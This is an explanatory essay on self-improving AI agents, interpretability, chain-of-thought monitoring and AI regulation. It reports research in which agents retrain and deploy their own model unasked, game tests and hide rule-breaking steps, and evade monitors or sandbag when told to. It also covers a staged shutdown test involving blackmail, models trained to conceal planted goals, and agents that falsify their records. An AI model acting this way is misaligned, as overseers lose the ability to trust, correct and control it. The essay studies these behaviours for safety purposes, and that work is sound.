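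In the workflow experiment, an automatic search spent 20 rounds looking for the way of working that scored best on coding problems, and settled on making three separate attempts and choosing the best. The agent's refusals of malicious requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 per cent, because the step that chose among the attempts tended to pick the most detailed one, and a refusal is rarely detailed. If the three attempts were independent and the agent refused only when all three did, the refusal rate would be 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent. Attempts at the same request are not independent, so the close match with the observed 5.6 per cent may be partly luck. A person reading this workflow would probably still have approved it, since choosing the best of three attempts sounds like good practice.

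The results for tools are harder to interpret. In 25 cases, agents wrote a tool for a harmless task and were then given a second task where security mattered. On average across eight models, they behaved unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases, either because the tool had a flaw or because they used it carelessly. There was no matching figure for agents that wrote a new program each time, so the result may mean only that language models often write insecure code. Even so, an agent that keeps insecure code will repeat the mistake.

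### Agents and their unchanged twins

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026), in *SEABENCH*, objected that the earlier study compared agents before and after they evolved but did not show that a particular failure came from the evolution rather than from chance. They gave each agent a twin that could not change. Both worked for a fictional person in a simulated office with linked emails, calendars, medical records and bank details. The changing agent first did ordinary tasks and could revise its standing instructions, its handling of memory or its tools, but its weights stayed fixed. The researchers then switched off further changes and gave both agents new tasks that they could complete without breaking any safety rule.

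The changing agents became more useful, completing 47.2 per cent of the later tasks compared with 35.7 per cent for their twins. But they failed 316 of the 720 safety tests, while the twins failed none.

That zero is less impressive than it looks, because a program had rewritten the test questions, up to five times each, to find versions where the changing agent failed and its twin stayed safe. The tests prove that such situations exist, but not that they are common. The count over all the versions the program tried is more informative. The changing agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32 per cent), and the twins failed 833 (24 per cent). In the 756 cases where only one of the pair failed, the changing agent failed 514 times, compared with about 378 expected by chance. Even this comparison probably overstates the effect, because the program was looking for failures by the changing agents.

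A difference of eight percentage points is much smaller than a fall from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, though the two studies measured different things with different models. The difference still matters, and in many cases it comes from learning something useful. One agent wrote a tool that hid private details only if someone asked it to, when it should have hidden them by default. In other cases, an agent added the word "always" to a rule that suited one task, and the rule then overrode a safety instruction. The frozen twins also failed almost a quarter of these tests, so going back to an agent that doesn't learn would hardly be safe.

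### Models that train themselves

Researchers have also let models change their own weights, which are harder to inspect than notes or tools. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a model writes its own study material. In one experiment, the model read a passage and wrote down what followed from it. A training program then adjusted the weights to fit these notes, and the model answered questions about the passage without seeing it. Notes that led to better answers earned a reward, so the model gradually learned to write more useful ones.

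Before this training, the model answered 32.7 per cent of the questions correctly. Training it on the passage itself raised the score only to 33.5 per cent. Training it on its own notes raised the score to 39.7 per cent, and to 47 per cent after it had learned to write better ones. Training it on notes by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, gave a slightly lower score of 46.3 per cent.

People kept a good deal of control over this process. They supplied the passages and the test questions, without which there would have been no reward. According to *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026), a system's changes to itself could in principle be any code, but SEAL limits the model to choosing training data and settings for a fixed training procedure. As the model learned new passages one after another, its answers about earlier ones gradually got worse. This forgetting would be a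 serious fault in a product. It also means that a safety test on one version is weak evidence about the next, even when each new lesson is harmless.

In SEAL, researchers asked the model to change itself. *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026 by Irregular, a lab that studies AI security, describes an experiment in which nobody asked the model to do this. The researchers used two copies of one open model. One ran an application that turned plain requests into "kelp", a database language the researchers had invented, and the other worked as a coding agent that maintained the application. The model had never seen kelp, so the application got every test question wrong.

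The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers and that it should make sure the system handled them, but they did not mention training. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* quotes the end of the prompt, "You have full shell access", meaning the agent could run any command on the machine. The agent decided that the model was the problem, trained it further and put the new version into service. The agent itself ran on the same model, so every later copy of it would run on the new version too.

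An agent can propose retraining without any wish to improve itself. Retraining is a sensible way to teach a model a new language, and the agent had access to the weights, the training tools and the means of installing a new version. Agents were more likely to propose retraining when they had those tools, and less likely when there was an obvious fix in the application's code. Capable models proposed it even when nothing in the task or the files suggested it, but they did not always complete it.

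Irregular also checked the repair for side effects. The researchers had planted six made-up secrets in the material the agent could train on, and the new model could reproduce three of them, TechRadar reports. In a separate test, they first taught the model to decline a harmless category of question. When they asked the agent to fix an application that declined too often, it retrained the model, which then stopped declining those questions. Both changes affected everything that ran on the model, though the agent had been asked to fix only one application.

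This experiment can fairly be called uncontrolled, because it lacked an ordinary control: many companies require someone else's approval before a programmer replaces a central piece of software. The people who set up this system had given the agent permission to train and to install, but had never decided whether it could do one after the other. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether changing the model is part of the agent's job, and evaluating any new model before it goes into service.

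### A model that edits its own weights

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and several collaborators reported that GPT-6 Astra had improved a far smaller model by changing its weights directly, without training it. The smaller model's score on a mathematics test rose sixfold. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that Astra could probably do this only because it had learned from earlier experiments in which people had done the same.

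Two weeks later, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* that a model had done this to itself. The model was a 27-billion-weight version of Qwen3.5, another open model from Alibaba. They gave it a copy of its own weights, its marked answers to practice problems and a place to run code, but blocked all the usual training methods. It could run the edited copy up to 20 times to see whether a change had helped.

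The model first noticed that most of its answers hit the length limit before they were finished, while 96 per cent of the finished ones were right. In one early session, it compared its internal activity in 20 finished answers with that in 20 unfinished ones. It then made the change

W ← W − 0.05 u uᵀ W

in a single layer. Here W is a table of weights, u is the direction in which the two sets of activity differed, and u uᵀ W is the part of the layer's output that points in that direction. The change weakens that part by 5 per cent. On 490 new problems, with eight answers to each, accuracy rose from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent.

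In later sessions, a program written by the researchers tested each proposed edit on problems the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit it. In eight such sessions, it withdrew five times and submitted three edits. The best edit, which increased a single setting by the same amount in many layers, raised accuracy by 6.6 points to 63.8 per cent. Fewer answers hit the length limit afterwards. On one problem, the original model had repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached that limit. The model seems to have become better at finishing its answers, which is useful but is not the same as becoming better at mathematics.

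Fan and colleagues emphasise that the accuracy of the model in use rose and never fell over the eight sessions. But every session started from the original weights, so the gains did not build on one another. The three edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, and three unequal gains in random order would be ascending one time in six.

A version of the model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that took its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, where no edit could make its score worse. The largest model partly repaired a copy of itself in which the researchers had overwritten part of one layer with noise. It found the damaged table of weights and raised the copy's accuracy from zero to 33 per cent, against 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. But it had also changed 19 other tables, and did not detect that those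 changes undid much of the repair. When the researchers applied only its change to the damaged table, accuracy reached 55 per cent.

The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article from the newspaper's automated newsroom, reported that nobody had independently replicated the result as of 26 November, and that the researchers measured accuracy and whether answers finished, but not safety. This omission is significant because models that trained themselves on harmless programming problems became less safe in experiments by Shao and colleagues. Fan and colleagues themselves want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself, after it has been tested for safety as well as for the task.

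### AI systems that help build their successors

Recursive self-improvement can happen when a model works on the next model, as researchers do, rather than editing itself. AI companies already use their models in this way. MiniMax, a Chinese company, says its model M2.7 handles 30 to 50 per cent of the workflow of one of its research teams, with people stepping in for critical decisions, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI model MiniMax M2.7 reportedly helped develop itself*. Both this figure and the 26 per cent that Anthropic gives for Claude are self-reported, and they measure different things, so they don't show which company is further ahead.

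Even the higher figure limits how much faster such a team could work. If the model does half the work instantly, people still have to do the other half, so the project takes half as long as before. If the model does 30 per cent, the team works at most 1 / (1 − 0.3), or about 1.4, times as fast. These estimates treat shares of the workflow as shares of working time and assume that the team attempts the same projects. The limit disappears only as the human share approaches zero, so critical decisions matter more than their number suggests.

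Anthropic has also tested whether a weaker model can improve a stronger one. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to make an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 behave better. Over about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 ideas and arrived at a training method that used about 2,400 examples. Digital Trends' *Anthropic just showed an early version of self-improving AI* reports that this brought the early version much closer to the finished Opus 4.8 on the ten behaviour problems in the test. People chose the problems, supplied the models and computing power, and judged whether the results were good enough.

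In the wider experiment, Anthropic monitored 1,601 runs and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4 per cent. Some agents tried to game the tests, and some hid steps that broke the rules. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating Anthropic found. Cheating also matters more here than in most work, because an agent that games a test of good behaviour could hand over a model that scores well on the test without behaving well.

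Other systems automate more of the process. ASI-Evolve, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, proposes changes to AI models, runs the experiments and uses the results to decide what to try next. It improved one component by 0.97 points on a standard test, compared with 0.34 for a human design. Xu Weixian, one of its researchers, said people always propose an experiment's purpose and core ideas, according to New Atlas' *Self-improving AI model has people talking*.

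Researchers at Meta and several universities have built what they call hyperagents, which can rewrite their own method of making improvements. In the rule θᵢ₊₁ = f(θᵢ, τᵢ, rᵢ), people normally write f and the agent cannot change it, but in a hyperagent part of f becomes part of θ. The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving* reports that one of these systems raised its score at predicting which papers an AI conference would accept from zero to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for an established program. The outer process, which tests new versions and stores the successful ones, stayed in place. If a system could also rewrite the test, it might raise its score without getting better at the task.

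None of these results demonstrates a loop that keeps itself going. SEAL's gains shrank after two rounds, and the Qwen model started afresh each time. The hyperagents kept improving over 100 rounds, but on tasks that came with a score. These are small experiments, and most used models well behind the best, so they are weak evidence of what a leading laboratory could do with its newest model. The results are consistent with Naam's estimate that the loop is still several times too weak to sustain itself, but do not confirm it.

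### What is in use, and what checking it would take

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), finds that self-improving agents are moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. The aim is for them to adapt controllably with little or no human input. Learning through memory has gone furthest. Anthropic's Dreaming feature, for example, lets agents review their past work between sessions and learn from their mistakes. AI companies also routinely use models to develop new ones, though people still direct the work. Models that retrain or edit themselves remain laboratory experiments, but Irregular's experiment used ordinary tools, so a company that runs its own open model could reproduce the conditions by accident.

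The learning already used in products is therefore the kind that people can most easily check. Shao and colleagues recommend keeping a permanent record of every change an agent makes to itself, running safety tests before a change takes effect, and having a reliable way to return to an earlier version. They also want a person to review any attempt to alter the agent's basic goals or safety rules. None of this is technically unusual, but it can be slow. If an agent changed after each of 200 tasks a day and each change needed ten minutes of safety tests, it would need more than 33 hours of testing every day. Its operator could instead collect the changes and test them together each night. The agent would then learn more slowly, and continual learning would become a series of tested versions, much like the updates developers already release.

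Operators can also watch what the agent does between tests. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5, and tried to stop harmful outputs before they reached anyone. It caught 56 of 79 harmful outputs and raised a false alarm in 11 of 113 safe cases. It caught about 90 per cent of the failures that came from changes to memory or standing instructions, but only 55 per cent of those from tools. When the mistake is in the code of a tool that the agent wrote weeks earlier, the agent's reasoning about using that tool can contain nothing suspicious.

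## Can people see what a trained system has learned?

A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning misses whatever the agent does not write down. If people could see what a system had learned, they would not have to depend on what it wrote. To do that, they could build systems simple enough to read or find ways to read the large networks that companies already use. Neither approach has yet worked well enough for the most capable models, and companies such as OpenAI rely heavily on reading the models' written reasoning.

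### Models simple enough to read

American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 facts about each person, and the company that sells it keeps the formula secret. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), compares it with a model that fits on an index card. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A computer found these rules in records from Broward County, Florida, and on those records they were about as accurate as COMPAS.

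The program that finds such rules looks for the list with the lowest total of

share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. Suppose λ is 0.01, and the best three rules get 34 per cent of cases wrong while the best four get 33.5 per cent wrong. The totals are 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37 and 0.335 + 0.04 = 0.375, so the program keeps the shorter list.

Rudin argued against the common practice of a company keeping its opaque model and adding a second, simpler model to explain it. If the simpler model matched the opaque model in every case, people could use the simpler one instead. If it matches in 90 per cent of cases, its explanations are wrong for the other 10 per cent.

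Two models can match closely and still work in different ways. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replied that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. If so, removing race from the formula wouldn't fix COMPAS, because race was never in it.

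Explanations of image networks can be even less informative. Many are maps highlighting the parts of a picture that most affected the network's answer. Rudin shows two such maps for the same photograph of a dog. One is meant to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and the other why it might be a flute, but they look almost identical.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, as Rudin supposes, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A defendant can check three facts on an index card far more easily than 130 entries on a form.

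Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the methods she tried differed by at most 1 per cent, and being able to read the results helped her team find faults in the data. Her COMPAS example is weaker than it looks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and she thinks people could read it if the company did not keep it secret. But she also cites studies in which standard machine-learning methods predicted arrests about as well as readable models.

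Her claim is strongest for data in tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of arrests. Text has no such columns, and what a word contributes depends on the words around it. A language model therefore has to build its own features during training, and nobody can read those features.

### A language model built to be readable

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to design language models that people could read. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights and set the rest to zero. In the most extreme models, about one weight in 1,000 was left nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections to trace. The researchers trained the models on Python code and gave them simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it.

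The researchers found a complete mechanism for that task, with 12 parts and 9 connections. One unit detects that a quotation mark has appeared. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later part of the network copies the type of the earlier mark. To check this, the researchers fixed the rest of the network at its average values, and performance on the task stayed intact. Removing the parts in the mechanism ruined performance.

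The researchers also used a second mechanism to predict a mistake. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It decides by averaging a "bracket" signal over all the text so far, rather than by counting open brackets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two open brackets give an average of 0.2 after 10 words but only 0.05 after 40. If the model treats anything above 0.1 as a list within a list, it will close the longer list with one bracket instead of two. The researchers expected this error in long lists, and it did appear, even in ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction like this is much better evidence that people understand a model than a plausible diagram is.

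But each mechanism took a researcher about a day, and the tasks were tiny. Gao and colleagues describe their models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the best models. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), found that people can explain a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights one by one, far more than in ordinary models. So far, these readable models are not capable enough for the work people want language models to do.

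### Looking inside an ordinary network

Interpretability researchers study the networks people use. When a network processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. These change from one text to the next, while the network's weights stay the same. Many of the activations respond to several unrelated things, which makes them harder to interpret than if each stood for one concept. One explanation is that there are more concepts to represent than numbers in a layer, so the network represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular mix of many numbers.

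A popular way to find these directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features. It learns without labels, so somebody has to work out afterwards what each feature means, as with the groups in k-means. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists several problems with the method, including features that change when researchers retrain it from a different random start.

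A pattern that appears whenever a text mentions spiders might not affect the model's answers, so researchers change the pattern and see whether the answer changes.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this with Anthropic's Claude models. They first calculated how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would affect the words the model might produce, either immediately or later. They averaged this over 1,000 texts, to separate what a pattern usually makes the model say from what it happens to do in one sentence. The result is a table of numbers, J, for each layer. To read a new set of activations h, they compute

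lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J h))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the model's own table for turning activations into a score for each word, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The words with the highest probabilities are a rough label for what the layer is processing. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens, after the mathematical name for a table like J.

They gave Claude the unfinished sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" was in neither the prompt nor the answer, 8, but the lens showed it in the middle layers. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of "spider" and "ant" in the activations:

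h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the directions for the two words, c is how much of each direction the activations h contain, and σ swaps the two amounts to give the new activations h′. Suppose a layer had only three numbers, and the first stood for "spider" and the second for "ant". If h is (5, 1, 2), then c is (5, 1), σ(c) is (1, 5), and h′ is (1, 5, 2). After the real swap, the model answered 6.

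To test whether the spider pattern simply contained a little of the answer "8", the researchers compared swapping the animals with swapping the answers directly. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and used it to find the number. Across 50 questions with a hidden middle step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70 per cent of cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer on the method, reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can at least try it themselves.

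The lens also misses most of what a network does. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" while Claude worked on a Spanish passage, and asked it to name an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The patterns the lens finds account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that removing the most active of these patterns left the model fluent but reduced its success at multi-step reasoning to nearly zero.

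Anthropic calls the contents of this space the model's "thoughts", but says the results do not show whether Claude feels anything. For safety, it matters more how much misconduct the lens would reveal. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens while Claude continued the passage, but the continuation did not depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a misaligned habit, with enough practice, might also work without the patterns the lens finds.

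### Finding a goal that somebody planted

The fairest test of these methods is to train a model to pursue a known goal and see whether the methods reveal that goal. Gurnee and colleagues used a model that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in how its answers were scored, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" as the model began to answer ordinary questions, even about multiplication. It showed neither word in a comparison model that had not been trained to pursue this goal. An older version of the lens did not show either word in the model that had.

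This is impressive, but the words "reward" and "bias" only narrow the search. Somebody who saw just those words wouldn't know what the model would do, and would still have to work out that its goal involved chocolate.

The researchers also examined Anthropic's cheating model, which had learned to game programming tests and then to misbehave more widely. As the model began answering ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "secretly". But many of these words had already appeared after the model read documents about cheating, before anyone rewarded it for cheating. The words may therefore partly reflect what it had read, and cannot by themselves establish what it was going to do.

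The lens was also useful in a staged test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an email assistant, finds out that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. While the model read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed these patterns and some related ones, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. This suggests that some of its good behaviour depended on detecting the test, although removing so many patterns may have disturbed the model in other ways. People could have learned about the detection more easily by reading the model's written reasoning, where it called the scenario a test in 71 per cent of the original runs.

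A broader experiment was less encouraging. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 hidden behaviours in 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. One version favoured Russia's interests in discussions of policy, and another gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. All 56 were also trained not to confess. An AI investigator running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An attempt counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

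The investigator succeeded in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without looking inside the model. It had another AI write the openings of many different texts for the model under investigation to continue. Tools that read or changed the activations raised the average from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the models that were easiest to investigate, but made the results slightly worse on the models with the strongest training against confession.

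Some of the fault lay with the investigator. One model was trained to fake solutions to impossible coding problems by writing the test answers into its code. The sparse autoencoder found features about programming competitions and the format of their problems, which was a good clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. In another case, the same tool raised success at detecting a bias against AI regulation from 1 attempt in 16 to 8 in 16, although two tools that didn't use the model's internals reached 15.

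The investigator was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the clues better. The experiment also came before the Jacobian lens. On the other hand, the researchers had put each behaviour into the model through narrow training, which can leave unusually clear traces. A goal that formed gradually during ordinary training might be harder to find. People have done better in at least one case. In an earlier exercise that Sheshadri and colleagues mention, three of four human teams discovered the hidden goal of the model that put chocolate in recipes.

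Researchers in the field are openly doubtful. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether present methods are suitable and sufficient for the failures that matter most. They also warn that interpretability could itself create false confidence if people understand a model only partly or wrongly. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, argued in 2025 that interpretability methods would not reliably find a deceptive model, though he still considered them worth having as one safeguard among several. None of these researchers wants to go back to judging models only by their behaviour, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it was watched.

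### Reading what the model writes down

Many current models write out a chain of thought before they answer. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak and colleagues, 2025), whose authors came from several competing companies, called this a "unique opportunity" to look for signs that a model intends to misbehave, although some misbehavior would go unnoticed.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gives two reasons why monitoring a model's written reasoning works. A model can do only so much calculation before it produces the next word, so on a hard problem it has to write down intermediate results, much as people do long multiplication on paper. Models have also been bad at leaving information out of their reasoning, even when told to.

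Training can preserve this openness or destroy it. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a programming task. Two are honest and fail. The other two cheat and pass, but only one of them mentions the cheating in its reasoning. If the score depends only on the result, the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 1, and each cheating attempt is 0.5 above the average of 0.5. Training then encourages cheating equally whether or not the model admits it. If the developers also subtract a point for reasoning that mentions cheating, the rewards are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25. The silent attempt is now 0.75 above average and the open one 0.25 below, so the model learns to keep cheating but stop mentioning it.

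OpenAI therefore tries not to grade the reasoning. Pachocki says this is the main reason the company hid the chain of thought from users of its first reasoning model, because showing it to customers would have created pressure to make it look good. He also notes that, although training does not directly reward a model for hiding a bad aim in ungraded reasoning, the model may not write down an aim that it can pursue without reasoning.

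A model's written reasoning is often incomplete. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed a model's answer. The written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Both models are now old, and following a hint takes little reasoning. A model planning a long series of actions has much more reasoning to write down.

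OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitors that read the reasoning can be far more effective than monitors that see only actions and answers. In the research behind it, Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, developed three kinds of test. One kind changes something in the model's task and checks whether the reasoning reveals the effect. The others check whether the reasoning reveals how the model reached its answer, or whether the answer has some property, such as flattering the user. The researchers score a monitor by multiplying two rates:

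score = share of bad cases it catches × share of good cases it clears

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the bad cases and clears 90 per cent of the good ones scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every bad case but clears no good ones, so it scores zero.

### Why the reasoning is becoming less reliable

Early in 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* treated models' lack of control over their reasoning as a reassuring limitation. In September the company released GPT-6 Astra, which has more control. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes Astra's documentation as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how much a monitor can learn from the model's reasoning.

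OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes evaded them in sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text. Most of these results come from tests in which people told Astra to hide something, so they show what it can do but don't establish what it does unprompted.

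OpenAI also considers Astra better behaved than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misconduct. But if the monitor relied on the written reasoning, part of that drop could be because the reasoning revealed less. OpenAI concludes that it needs to audit models using more than their chain of thought.

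Pachocki offers three explanations for the decline. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and because developers have to supervise many of those messages, it is harder to leave the reasoning unsupervised. The models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Finally, better pretraining lets them solve more problems without writing anything down, which weakens the first of Korbak's two reasons.

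Changes in design could make a model's reasoning harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, a design in which the network passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more computation before it produces a word. The safety experts the magazine interviewed feared that other companies would copy the design and extend it until people could no longer read any of the reasoning, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Pachocki hopes to combine written reasoning with monitors that read activations directly, which would help if the two kinds of monitor tend to miss different things.

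### Ten bad actions in a million

Even an excellent monitor has trouble finding something rare. A monitor that catches 99 per cent of bad actions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of good ones gets 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98, on the scoring rule above, which is almost perfect. Suppose agents take a million actions, of which 10 are bad.

| | Actions | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | about 10 |
| Good | 999,990 | about 10,000 |

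Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking them all takes more than 830 hours, or about 21 working weeks. After 500 false alarms, that person may be reading less carefully. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one good action in 100,000.

Real monitors can be much worse than this. The monitor that Das and colleagues built for self-changing agents raised false alarms at a rate of about 97,000 per million.

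A second monitor can help a lot if it makes different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and fully independent of it, about 100 false alarms would come from both monitors, as would nearly all of the 10 real ones. Two monitors that read the same written reasoning are not independent, because a misleading passage can fool both. A monitor that reads activations would be a better second monitor if it were accurate enough.

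The problem is also smaller when bad actions come in clusters. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so an operator who missed most of their actions could still have noticed a sudden rise in alarms from one group of machines, which a single bad action by one agent would not cause.

### What a look inside can settle

For the worry about goals nobody chose, these tools are much better at confirming a suspicion than at clearing a model. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 58 per cent of the time, as the best tool did in the AuditBench experiment. If the audit finds nothing, and we assume it never accuses an innocent model, the chance falls to

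(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5 per cent

On the hardest group of models, the tools succeeded 22.2 per cent of the time on average, which would leave the chance at about 8 per cent. That reduction is useful, but it isn't enough to justify giving a system control of a power station. A real goal could also be harder to find than a planted one, so even these figures may be optimistic.

Whether people can follow how a system reached a conclusion depends on the kind of system. Anyone can follow Rudin's rules from beginning to end. With a large network, people can sometimes recover a few steps. When Claude worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, 42 and 49 in the right order. But people already knew what the steps should be, and a list of words or numbers from each layer would be a poor guide to a proof with hundreds of steps.

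A partial view of what a network has learned can still be enough to challenge a decision. If a bank's network refused a woman a loan, researchers might find a pattern in its activations that represents her neighbourhood. If changing that pattern turned the refusal into an approval, she would know what to dispute. The activations would not show whether her neighbourhood was a good reason to refuse her.

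## What the law requires to be disclosed, and how it treats systems that keep learning

The woman the bank refused can use what researchers find in its network only if somebody tells her, and in Europe she has some right to be told. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer whom a mobile phone company had turned down after an automated credit check. The court held that under data protection law, such a person can demand an explanation of how the system used their data. A complicated formula is not enough. The company might instead explain how far different data would have changed the result.

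Legal transparency duties like this can only require people to disclose what somebody knows or can find out. Rudin has proposed going further and banning opaque models for serious decisions wherever a model people can understand performs as well. The EU's AI Act does not include such a ban.

### What companies must tell, and whom

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that do certain listed tasks, such as assessing applicants for loans or jobs, and AI in products such as medical devices that already need an outside safety check. Article 13 requires suppliers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users, meaning the bank or hospital rather than the applicant or patient, to interpret the output and use it properly. Suppliers must give these users instructions that cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances in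 which it may be dangerous, and how people can oversee it.

Article 13 only partly addresses the worry about conclusions nobody can follow. The instructions must describe any features that help explain the output "where applicable", so a system without such features may still comply. The article does little about goals nobody chose, because the supplier states the system's purpose, but the system may have learned a different goal.

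None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed jobs and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which include medical devices, according to the National Law Review. If a type of system was lawfully on the market before these dates, companies can keep selling it without meeting the duties until they significantly change its design. That gives them a reason to sell early and to delay redesigns, including ones that would make a system safer.

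The duties for general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. Article 53 requires developers to document how they trained and tested a model and to give these records to the authorities on request. They must also tell companies that build on the model what it can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data, which is the kind of information people used to identify the mistake about Google's model and Bengali.

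Article 55 adds duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers must try to provoke bad behaviour in tests, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The accompanying code of practice lists loss of control as one of the risks, so Article 55 addresses the worry about goals that nobody chose. But the reports go to officials, and the public may never see them.

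American states have focused on the most advanced developers. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) calls California's SB 53 the first US law to regulate them. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This last duty matters because most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a model OpenAI had not released.

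Developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's emergency services office, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to get round its developer's controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had tried to falsify their own records, but nobody was hurt. Whether this must be reported depends on how much it increased the risk of a catastrophe, which the developer is the first to judge. The maximum penalty for a violation is $1 million, less than 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million threshold.

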